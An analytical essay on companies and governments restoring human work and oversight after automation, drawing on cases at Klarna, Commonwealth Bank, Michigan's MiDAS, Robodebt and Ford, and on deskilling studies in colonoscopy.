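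The other reading, that Klarna added a premium human service while it continued automating, fits better. In the podcast interview of February 2026, Siemiatkowski compared AI service to factory-made furniture, which everyone gets because it is cheap, and human service to an artisan's work. The pay is consistent with this. Klarna's saving of $40 million on 700 full-time equivalents comes to about $57,000 each. Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant*, an advertisement for the pilot, offers 400 kronor (about $41) an hour, or about $70,000 for a year of 1,700 hours. The comparison is rough, since the $40 million may not cover a full year, but Klarna does not seem to have sought cheaper labour than its suppliers provided.

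There is still some support for reading Klarna's return to human service as a correction. Siemiatkowski says he argued inside the company that the focus on cost had gone too far and that everyone who wants a human connection should get one, which is a broader promise than a service for VIPs. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports his claim that satisfaction with the new agents is "through the roof". He gave no numbers, and customers who work part-time for a company they love may be unusually good agents whom Klarna cannot find by the thousand. Still, Klarna had plausibly spent too little on human support and decided to improve it. That would be a correction to the quality of the human service, not to the amount of automation.

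Both announcements also served Klarna's public image. For much of this period, the company was preparing to sell shares. It paused the listing in April 2025 and completed it that September. Leggett wondered how much of the cost saving was for appearances before the listing. The same doubt applies to the recruitment drive, which reassured customers but began with just two freelance agents. Where the interviews and the operating figures conflict, the figures deserve more weight, even though most of them also come from Klarna.

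### The four measures

The restored share depends heavily on the unit. The table assumes that people answered every chat before the launch.

| Unit | Before | After the cut | Later | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats that people handle | 100% | About 33% (2024) | About 33% (May 2025) | 0 |
| Agents needed, in full-time equivalents | 3,000 | About 2,300 (2024) | No published figure | Unknown |
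| Quarterly cost of service and operations | $60m (2023 average) | $51m (2024 average) | $58m (second quarter of 2026) | About 0.8 |

The share of chats is the best of these units because it measures the task the assistant took over and does not change just because Klarna gains customers. By this measure, no work had returned to human agents when Siemiatkowski announced the recruitment drive, and Klarna has reported no later fall in the assistant's share. Even if the two pilot agents were added to the outsourced workforce, they restored only 2 of 700 full-time equivalents, or about 0.3%.

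Klarna was spending less on customer service per active user than before, even though its total spending had risen enough to undo most of the cut. Its active users grew from roughly 86 million in the third quarter of 2024 to 120 million in the second quarter of 2026.

The delay was about fifteen months, from the launch in February 2024 to the announcement in May 2025. Klarna has not disclosed when managers first noticed a problem.

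Klarna has not published its switching costs either, but they were probably low. It owed the agents no severance pay, because they worked for its suppliers. To go back, it could have ordered more hours from the same suppliers. More than 2,000 of their agents were still answering Klarna's customers, so the skills needed for the work had not disappeared. However, Leggett says that Klarna lost representatives with institutional knowledge, which would have raised the cost somewhat.

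Because going back would have been cheap, the band of inaction was narrow. Klarna still did not go back, so its losses on the chats that the assistant handled were probably no larger than the savings. If so, the decline in human work is lasting but not sticky. This inference covers only losses that Klarna bears, and a customer who gets a useless answer and gives up costs the company very little.

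The pilot began by May 2025, and Siemiatkowski was still describing it as a success in February 2026, so it lasted at least nine months. Klarna could easily end it by no longer offering work to the agents, who are freelancers and choose their own hours.

### Whether any oversight returned

A customer who can leave the chatbot and speak to a person has a way to get a mistake corrected. This is a weak form of human oversight because it works only when the customer notices the mistake. If the assistant says that a payment due on the 10th is due on the 20th, the customer has no reason to ask for an agent, pays late and owes a fee. No agent sees the conversation unless the customer later complains.

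It is not clear that Klarna had reduced its oversight of the assistant. In 2024 Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company monitored the assistant's mistakes very closely and aimed to make them rarer and less severe than those of human agents. He did not say who did the monitoring or how many conversations they read. There are no figures for human review before or after May 2025, so we can't calculate how much of any lost oversight Klarna restored.

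Besides answering customers, the new agents are expected to identify trends, report what they learn and help refine Klarna's AI tools, according to the advertisement. A more detailed version, Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant (Fully Remote)*, also lists documenting recurring problems and using AI assistants to turn these into recommendations. An agent who keeps meeting customers whom the chatbot has misinformed could therefore get the fault fixed. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, though, these agents belong to the task layer, because their job is to serve customers. They can report a fault in the chatbot, but their advertised duties do not include overriding its answers or taking it offline.

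Meanwhile the assistant began handling more sensitive questions. At launch it could not tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, but by the time of the interview with Big Technology it could. A wrong answer about a refusal is hard for the customer to recognise and may do more harm than a wrong answer about whether a payment has arrived.

Klarna's closest public description of systematic human review came on its November 2025 earnings call. Siemiatkowski said that the company interviewed over 200 consumers and visually inspected 5,000 interactions in detail every week, which led to about 20 improvements. He presented this as a way to improve products, with the value of each improvement estimated in profit, and did not say how many of the interactions were chats with the assistant. Even if all were, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the roughly 300,000 errands that the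 assistant handled each week. A sample of that size is good at finding common faults but slow to find rare ones. An error in one conversation in a thousand would appear in the sample about five times a week. An error in one conversation in 50,000 would affect about six customers a week, but reviewers would see it only about once in ten weeks.

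## Commonwealth Bank and reversals forced from outside

Klarna chose to recruit human agents again, and nobody outside the company could check its reasons. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service roles while a union was challenging the cut before a tribunal. The bank had declared the roles redundant about three weeks earlier because an AI "voice bot" was taking calls.

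Outside pressure worked much more slowly in two older cases. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department each stopped having people check accusations against benefit claimants. Lawsuits restored human review after nearly two years in Michigan and more than three in Australia.

### Two accounts of the same call centre

The voice bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line in June 2025. It asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports that it also verified callers' identities and told them their balances.

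In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, which left employees free for more complex questions. Lahiri reported for Reuters that the bank was consulting on the affected roles and looking for other jobs for the employees, and that the bank denied the union's claim that it was moving work abroad. The bank told iTnews that it had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking.

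Employees told the union that calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, and that the bank repeatedly refused to disclose its call volumes.

The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was weak support for cutting 45 roles, even if it was accurate. It works out to about 44 calls a week per role, or nine per working day. If an agent answers 40 calls a day, ten people could handle all 2,000. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, and the bank may have had other reasons for cutting some of the roles.

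The two accounts are also compatible. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, puts the bank's contact centre staff at 2,400. At 40 calls a day each, they would answer 480,000 calls a week, so the bot would have removed about 0.4 per cent of the total. If customers made 1 per cent more calls for some unrelated reason, the queue would grow even though the bot was working as the bank described. Managers needed to know how many calls people would still have to answer, which they could not work out from the number the bot had removed.

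The bank's later explanation points to this kind of mistake. The union says management admitted that it had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue over several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen. In its public statement, the bank said only that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant.

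### How the union could use what its members knew

Employees who notice that managers have misjudged the workload can usually do little about it, but those at Commonwealth Bank had a contract that defined redundancy and could take a dispute about it to a tribunal.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA sacking Australian workers while hiring for the same role in India* quotes the definition of redundancy in the bank's enterprise agreement, the collective contract that covers its employees. A position is redundant if nobody needs to do the work any more, if the work moves too far away to commute, or if the bank splits the duties among other positions. The union quoted the clause in a separate dispute about jobs moving to India, but the bank's admission that the 45 roles "were not redundant" fits the same test. Under such a clause, the union has to show that the work still needs doing, not that the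 bot gives bad answers. Employees working overtime to answer calls are good evidence that the work remains.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. The bank conceded before the Commission ruled on the 45 roles. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reported the reversal on 21 August, four days before the next hearing in the union's disputes with the bank.

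The bank attributed the reversal to a three-week review that uncovered an error, while the union credits its members' pressure and the tribunal. The timing supports the union's account, although the tribunal hearing was not the only pressure on the bank. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, was about to attend a national roundtable on productivity, and the Finance Sector Union's *‘A shameful act’* had used the cuts to question his place there. An internal review might eventually have found the same error without this pressure. But managers already had the call data when they announced the cuts, so the bank probably acted in August because ignoring the data had become more damaging.

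The same union had much less success with the same bank over 283 other job cuts, mostly because the facts were harder to establish. Call centre employees could see that the phones kept ringing, but a software engineer in Sydney can't easily see whether a new colleague in Bangalore is doing the same job. The bank had denied that it was replacing any of the 283 jobs abroad. Robbie (2025), in *'These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny'*, reports that the Commission directed the bank to carry out a review, which found two roles whose work was being done in India. The bank said that most of the team for those roles was already there. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*, the bank then withdrew 30 advertisements for jobs in India with the same titles as jobs it was cutting in Australia. The Commission recommended better procedures, but the union did not announce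 that any of the 283 jobs had been saved.

The Finance Sector Union saved 11 more roles at about the same time. In *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*, the union lists five in a unit that deals with brokers, five in consumer finance and one in digital accessibility, but doesn't say whether AI had anything to do with those cuts.

Most workers do not have a union to press for a reversal. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* puts union membership at 13.1 per cent of workers in Australia and 9.9 per cent in the United States.

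### A cheap reversal

The bank offered the 45 employees a choice of staying in their roles, moving to another job in the bank or leaving with a redundancy payment. Because it did so within weeks, it did not have to recruit or train anyone. Most of the 45 may never have stopped working. This makes the case a borderline reversal. It is close to a plan that a company drops before anyone leaves, except that the bot had already taken over part of the task and the bank had told people their jobs were gone.

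The bank restored all the roles it had cut on paper, but fewer in practice. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked for the bank for 25 years, told its annual meeting in October that some of the jobs on offer were not the ones people had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied, "We made a mistake." Sullivan took the redundancy payment because the bank had offered her a different role, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Workers call for more involvement in AI adoption*. The bank has not published how many of the others stayed.

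The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can catch a mistaken cut early, but we can learn little from it about how hard it is to rebuild a team that has gone. In terms of the band of inaction, the cost of return was close to zero. If the dispute had taken a year, the bank would have had to find and train new people, and it might have admitted the error and apologised without rebuilding the team.

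The case is also about workers rather than oversight of AI. The 45 roles were mostly in customer service, and neither the bank nor the union mentioned anyone who checked what the voice bot told callers. Sullivan is a partial exception. She had spent several years writing scripts for a separate text chatbot, Bumblebee, and testing its responses, which is a form of human review. She expected to move to other work when the testing ended, but lost her job instead. The dispute did not address who would test the chatbot's answers afterwards.

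Oversight may have declined in a less visible way while calls were rising. Team leaders in call centres usually listen to calls and help agents with difficult ones. When they answer the phones themselves, they have less time for this, so a shortage of agents can reduce review without anyone deciding to cut it.

### What the bank cut in 2026

The bank cut many more jobs the following year, but those cuts mostly affected other people, and the bank attributed few of them to AI. They are therefore weak evidence that the reversal didn't last.

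| Round in 2026 | Roles | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 300, mostly in technology | The bank made no direct link |
| April | About 120, including 43 at its subsidiary Bankwest | About six roles affected by automation |
| July | 176 in technology and engineering | The dispute was about hiring in India |
| September | 172 in technology | The bank cited "structural and operational" changes |

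In February the union disclosed the cuts on the same day that Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced a three-year, A$90 million programme to help employees learn new skills and find other roles. Capital Brief's *How CBA set the tone as corporate Australia faces AI jobs crossroads* notes that the bank's announcement did not mention the cuts. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit* describes the case of the 45 as a catalyst for the union's talks with the bank about better protection, so the dispute may have had some effect beyond those 45 jobs. It also says that the 45 lost their jobs to chatbots they had trained, but does not mention that the bank had offered the jobs back.

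The April round of job cuts shows how headlines can exaggerate the role of AI. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) puts the number of positions directly affected by automation at six of the 120, or 5 per cent. Retail Banker International attributes the estimate of about six to the union, which had no obvious reason to understate it.

By September the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts for the year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The four rounds in the table add up to about 770, so the union's total must include smaller rounds or employees the bank was moving elsewhere. The bank said more than 500 people whose roles it had cut that year had found other jobs within the bank. If both figures are right, up to half of the cuts did not result in someone leaving.

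None of these rounds is known to have cut the 45 customer service roles again. A second cut to the same team because of the same bot would have undone the reversal, and the union, which was negotiating a new enterprise agreement throughout 2026, would have had strong reason to publicise it. The restoration has therefore probably lasted at least fifteen months, to November 2026. I infer this from the absence of reports, since the bank doesn't publish the size of the team.

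The reasons the bank gave in 2026 were also harder to test. In July 2025 it had named a system and a number of calls, which employees could compare with what they saw at work. A year later a spokesperson said that "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve", which nobody could disprove with call logs. Whether or not the bank intended this, a union has much less to dispute when a company explains its cuts vaguely.

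The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of parliamentary hearings in November. The committee's chair, Ed Husic, had criticised a rival, NAB, for cutting its technology, risk and compliance divisions. NAB's cuts may matter more for oversight than cutting the 45 call centre roles did, because risk and compliance staff are among the people who check what a bank's systems do.

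### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The two public cases bear more directly on oversight, because in both, institutions removed human review itself. Neither system was AI in the modern sense. Both matched records and applied fixed rules, so their error rates are no guide to the accuracy of current AI. The cases are useful because they show how long institutions can go without a check they badly need.

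In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Previously, an employee would have examined a discrepancy and decided whether it was fraud, but MiDAS could handle the whole process without one. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, or gave answers that matched certain patterns, the system found them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

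The agency's later reviews found that most of these findings were wrong. It first reviewed 22,427 automated findings and overturned 93 per cent of them. A wider review found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. In total, the wider review identified about 44,000 false findings of fraud.

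The second group shows that "human review" can mean something less than a careful, independent examination of each case. An employee had been involved in those cases, and the agency still got nearly half of them wrong. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure the value of review, because the cases that reached an employee may have been different from the start.

Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued the agency in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings that August, 22 months after they began. In October the US Department of Labor told all states that a computer match alone was not enough. Michigan changed its law in 2017, so that an employee must examine the facts and decide independently before the agency can find a claimant guilty of fraud. This makes the restored review more durable than anything at Klarna or Commonwealth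 Bank, because a manager can't drop it to save money. The state also repaid about $21 million and later agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made a similar change on a larger scale. It had long compared the income that people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer investigated, obtaining payslips or asking the employer if necessary. The department handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which was fully automated from July 2016, it sent up to 20,000 letters a week asking people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

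Averaging gives wrong results when income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight when averaged over 26 fortnights. The system therefore treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and calculates that the department overpaid her and she owes money, even though she reported everything correctly.

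Robodebt has no error rate comparable with Michigan's, because some of the people pursued may have been overpaid, even though averaging could not prove it. In approving a class action settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Many people knew that something was wrong long before the scheme ended. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging as early as 2014. From early 2017, newspapers and a volunteer campaign called #NotMyDebt published people's stories. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government could have taken the question to a higher body by appealing, but it didn't. And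 because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt could not rely on the ruling.

The Commonwealth Bank and Robodebt disputes both reached a tribunal, but with almost opposite effects. The bank's union was contesting one decision about 45 people, so a concession settled the matter for all of them. A person who won against Robodebt at the tribunal had only their own debt cancelled, and the department could keep pursuing the others.

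The government could also end a court case by dropping the debt in dispute. When Madeleine Masterton challenged hers in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department withdrew it. Deanna Amato brought her own case in June. On 19 November, after three years and four months of full automation, the department told its staff that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later, the government conceded in court that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

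The department could stop easily because it needed only an instruction to obtain further evidence, not new technology or rare expertise. But the damage was expensive to repair. The government refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million in the class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

### Where the delay came from

| Case | What people had done before | Who forced the change | Delay |
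|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Answered some customer calls | A union, before a tribunal | About three weeks |
| Michigan | Examined suspected fraud | Claimants and a union, in federal court | 22 months |
| Robodebt | Checked income with payslips and employers | Individual claimants, in federal court | 3 years and 4 months |

In the two public cases, most of the delay came before anyone filed a suit that could threaten the whole scheme. Michigan's system ran for 18 months before the federal lawsuit and four months after it. Robodebt ran for about 31 months before Masterton's case and nine months after it. The institutions could change quickly once a court might compel them, but until then nobody with enough information and legal standing had forced them to.

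A benefit claimant is badly placed to force a reversal. A customer who waits too long on the phone can move to another bank, which costs the first bank money, but an unemployed person in Michigan has only one agency to apply to. The agency lost nothing when it wrongly accused someone, and might even collect a penalty. Claimants also couldn't see the pattern, because each knew of only one error and only the agency could count them all. Bank employees saw the whole queue every day and had a union that could combine their reports.

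By early 2017, Australian newspapers had explained how Robodebt's income averaging worked and why it failed, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years. The bank's employees had a way to make their employer defend its decision as a whole, but Robodebt's critics had no way to make the government do so until 2019.

Three cases are too few to establish how much each of these differences matters. The bank also had much less to lose by giving way, since 45 salaries are a trivial cost to a company with a yearly profit of about A$10 billion, while the Australian government had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget. And because someone eventually forced a change in all three cases, they leave out any agency whose claimants never found a lawyer, where the delay is still growing and unrecorded.

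The comparison suggests that a long delay does not necessarily mean human review was hard to restore. When the people harmed cannot leave or see the data, a decline in oversight can last for years simply because the institution has no reason to end it. Publishing error rates might shorten the delay, and so might a rule that suspends all decisions made in the same way after one successful appeal.

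## Ford and the rebuilding of expert review

Ford, the American carmaker, had to find people who could tell from a part's design how it would fail, whereas Australia's welfare department could end Robodebt with an instruction because its officers still knew how to check a payslip. In June 2026, Ford executives said that the company had relied too heavily on automated quality systems and had brought in about 350 experienced specialists over three years to review designs and correct the AI tools. Ford therefore restored human review as well as human labour. There is no good evidence for the claim in many headlines that Ford dismissed engineers, gave their work to AI and then rehired the same people.

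### What the specialists do

Ford's executives briefed reporters on 24 June, the day before the research firm J.D. Power ranked Ford first among mainstream brands in its survey of new-car quality. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* reprints Bloomberg's account, the fullest of the briefing. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product if given the design requirements, and had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers.

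Neither of them named the tools that had disappointed Ford, and the company still uses AI for inspection. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, describes a system that uses smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator to any fault. Ford runs it in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras, and is pleased with it. Software can check assembly fairly easily because someone has already defined what a correct connection looks like. A camera can detect a loose hose, but not a design that runs the hose too close to the exhaust, where it will crack after three winters. Ford seems to have kept AI for checking assembly and brought in engineers to find design flaws.

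The specialists, whom Ford calls "gray beards", run mandatory weekly design reviews. Ford told Rogelberg that they serve as "internal auditors" who look for possible failures and remove them before a design reaches the factory. They also train junior engineers and reprogram the AI tools. The Next Web (2026) adds that they are rebuilding the flow of training data for those tools.

Ford's review is much closer to oversight than anything Klarna announced. Klarna's new agents can report a fault in the chatbot, while Ford's specialists examine designs before they take effect and can change the tools that let errors through. Ford has not said whether a specialist can block a design. The meetings are mandatory, but the design team may not have to accept the specialists' advice. Ford also has not said how much of the work under review comes from AI. Where an engineer drew a part and no automated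 system assessed it, the review is a valuable check on human work but not oversight of AI.

### Whether AI had replaced them

*Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Ford had hired engineers after laying them off for AI. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) reported that Ford had fired many of its engineers in favour of AI and rehired them when quality fell. The claim then appeared in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, where the AI-generated summary in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* states that Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI systems. The monitor also classified each of eleven articles about the news, seven as reports of harm that AI had caused and four as background, although all eleven covered the same announcement.

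Ford's own wording is different. It told Rogelberg that it had "hired" more than 350 experienced specialists. In an almost identical statement to the car website Motor1, it said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Rosenholtz prints that statement in full in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* and notes that Motor1 changed its story and headline after receiving it.

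The accounts can be reconciled because the 350 engineers probably include people who had left Ford, people who had never worked there and people who had never left. Bloomberg's report says that "many" were former employees and that others came from suppliers, and Galhotra said that Ford had "brought back" specialists. AInauten News, in a machine-written summary of The Verge's report, says that Ford hired, promoted or brought back the 350. Ford has not published how many belong to each group, so outsiders know only that it rehired fewer than 350.

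In August 2022 Ford announced about 3,000 job cuts, some of them among its combustion-engine engineers. Fortune (2022) reported that managers thought Ford's costs were too high compared with General Motors, Stellantis and Tesla, and that chief executive Jim Farley wanted a leaner company for the move to electric vehicles. In June 2023 Ford cut several hundred more salaried jobs, mostly in engineering. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) gives the same two reasons and puts the 2022 round at 3,000 employees plus 1,000 contractors. Farley had said that the engineering department was overstaffed by about 25 per cent, according to Ford Authority's *New Round Of Ford Layoffs Rumored This Week In Engineering* (2025).

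None of these reports mentions AI as a reason. It is possible that managers felt safe in cutting experienced engineers because they expected automated tools to fill the gap, but nobody at Ford has said so. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) has a more defensible headline than most, since it links the hiring to lost experience without blaming AI for the loss. (Its figure presumably includes other rounds of cuts.)

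Ford probably lost experienced people mainly because of cost, relied increasingly on automated systems to maintain quality, and then found that the systems could not do it. It is therefore a looser example of a reversal than Commonwealth Bank, where managers named the bot that had taken over the work. Whether Ford rehired an engineer or promoted one matters a great deal for jobs but less for oversight. If Ford promotes an engineer from drawing parts full-time to reviewing other people's parts full-time, it gains a reviewer without rehiring anyone.

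### The improvement in quality

Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. By July 2025 Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, more than any carmaker had issued in a full year. One of them, covering nearly 700,000 vehicles, was expected to cost about $570 million. In J.D. Power's 2025 survey, Ford came tenth among mainstream brands, with quality below the industry average. A year later it came first among mainstream brands, and only the luxury brands Porsche and Genesis did better overall. The Next Web gives its score as 152 problems per 100 vehicles.

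Recalls have been less encouraging so far. At the time of the announcement, Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States. Rosenholtz wrote that it was on course for fewer recalls in 2026 than in 2025, but possibly with more vehicles affected. The J.D. Power results and the recall figures can differ because J.D. Power asks owners about the first 90 days, while a recall may concern a car that Ford designed many years ago. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" and would not say when they would fall. He may well be right about the lag, in which case the best evidence on whether the specialists prevent serious failures will take years to arrive.

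Farley said that warranty and recall costs were already falling and that this was worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to Ford. He was describing the whole company's costs, though some articles credit the full amount to the returning engineers. The $4.8 billion and the roughly $1 billion in warranty and materials costs that Ford reportedly expects for 2026 probably cover different things, so comparing them could be misleading.

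Even if quality has improved as much as the survey suggests, the specialists' share of the credit is unknown, because Ford changed so much else:

| Change | Faults it could reduce |
|---|---|
| In 2023 Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra | Faults that arise when departments do not share information |
| Ford expanded camera inspection across its plants | Assembly errors |
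| Ford created a 40-person software quality team and added over 100,000 AI-powered tests | Software errors |
| Ford took a harder line with suppliers in 2025 | Defective parts |

The Next Web reports the software changes, and *Ford is Celebrating Huge Quality Strides* (Conway, 2026) reports the pressure on suppliers. Any of these could have raised Ford's rank, and three of them would show up quickly in a survey of new cars. Better design reviews should take longer, since a part has to go from drawing to production before an owner can notice that it works. Ford had been adding specialists for about two years when it ranked tenth. Perhaps their work had not yet reached the cars on sale, or perhaps the other changes produced most of the improvement.

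Ford could test how much the specialists contributed to the improvement by recording what each weekly review catches, noting whether an automated tool had already passed the design, and comparing later failures in reviewed parts with those in similar parts that were not reviewed. Until it publishes such data, the claim that the specialists were "at the heart" of the improvement rests on the judgment of executives who know the company well but were explaining a success to reporters.

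### Why expertise is slow to rebuild

According to TechSpot, Ford executives said the problems arose because experienced engineers had left, and much of what they knew was undocumented and never reached the data that trained the AI tools.

A bracket can meet every written requirement for strength and weight and still be badly designed. An engineer who worked on an earlier truck may remember that a similar bracket rusted where salt water collected in a fold, and that the team solved the problem with a drain hole. The drawing shows the hole but not the reason for it. Someone simplifying the part may remove the hole, and a tool trained only on requirements and drawings has no basis for flagging the change. When the engineer leaves, Ford loses both a reviewer and the information it would need to build a better tool, and nobody notices the loss until the brackets begin to rust.

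Ford can recover such knowledge in three ways. It can bring back former employees, but fewer are available each year as they retire for good or find other work. It can hire from suppliers, whose engineers know the parts well but may not know which mistakes Ford has already made. Or it can train junior engineers, which takes longest, because they have to see how their designs turn out. If a design takes four years to go from first drawings to a useful record on the road, an engineer needs twelve years to follow three in succession.

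Catalini, Hui and Wu predict a shortage of juniors because firms are automating entry-level work. Ford had junior engineers, but too few experienced people to teach them. It now relies heavily on the same 350 people to review designs, teach junior engineers and repair the AI tools. A company under pressure to reduce recalls has an obvious reason to favour the tools, since work on them may improve quality this year, while teaching may only produce new reviewers in the 2030s.

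Money was probably not the main obstacle. If each specialist cost Ford $250,000 a year, all 350 would cost less than $90 million a year, or under 2 per cent of Ford's recall costs in 2024. Yet Ford took three years to assemble them, at about ten a month. Carscoops' *Jim Farley Says It Took Ford Four Years* (2026) dates the start of the wider quality effort to about 2022, the year of the large job cuts. Ford has not said whether suitable people were hard to find or managers were slow to see that they needed them.

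Ford has not published how many people reviewed designs before the experienced engineers left, or how often, so the share of its earlier expert review that it has restored is unknown. Dividing 350 by the number of jobs cut in 2022 would not give that share, because most of those employees were not expert reviewers. The earliest hires may have been in place for about three years by June 2026, which would make this the longest-lasting restoration among the corporate cases so far. Ford's experience shows that a company can rebuild expert review while the experts are still alive and willing to work. But Ford acted after losing billions, so its case is little evidence of whether a company with moderate losses would do the same.

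### When the experts stay but use AI

Ford lost expertise when its engineers left. Experts who stay may also become worse at their work because they use AI. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres used the software on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months or so before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

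Before they began using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were an estimated 31 per cent lower.

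The study could not randomise when doctors first used the AI, and Poland suspended its national screening programme at the same time, in January 2022. The suspension freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall was also largest in the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

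I doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall, because doctors who had the AI switched on in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. In randomised trials, such software usually raises detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerate the benefit because AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance. A simpler possibility, which could also be true, is that the patients or the working conditions had changed for everyone.

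Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning and treats the Polish result as a reason for further research, not as proof of how large or lasting the effect is. That caution seems right. Doctors with decades of practice are also unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. If the AI did cause the fall, they more likely became less attentive when it was off, and attention may be easier to restore than knowledge.

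A Norwegian trial bears more directly on recovery. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
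|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a growth, so a small lasting loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The trial doesn't quite show this, because it never measured how the doctors performed unaided during the period when they were using AI, so their skill may have fallen and recovered or may never have fallen.

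These results are mildly reassuring for firms that keep their experts and let them practise. They don't help a firm whose experts have left, and they don't cover people who depend on AI for ten years. Someone who returns to unaided work after a few months still has most of what they knew, but Ford's junior engineers had never been taught the lesson, so they could not recover it through practice alone.

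### Counting the cost of return in advance

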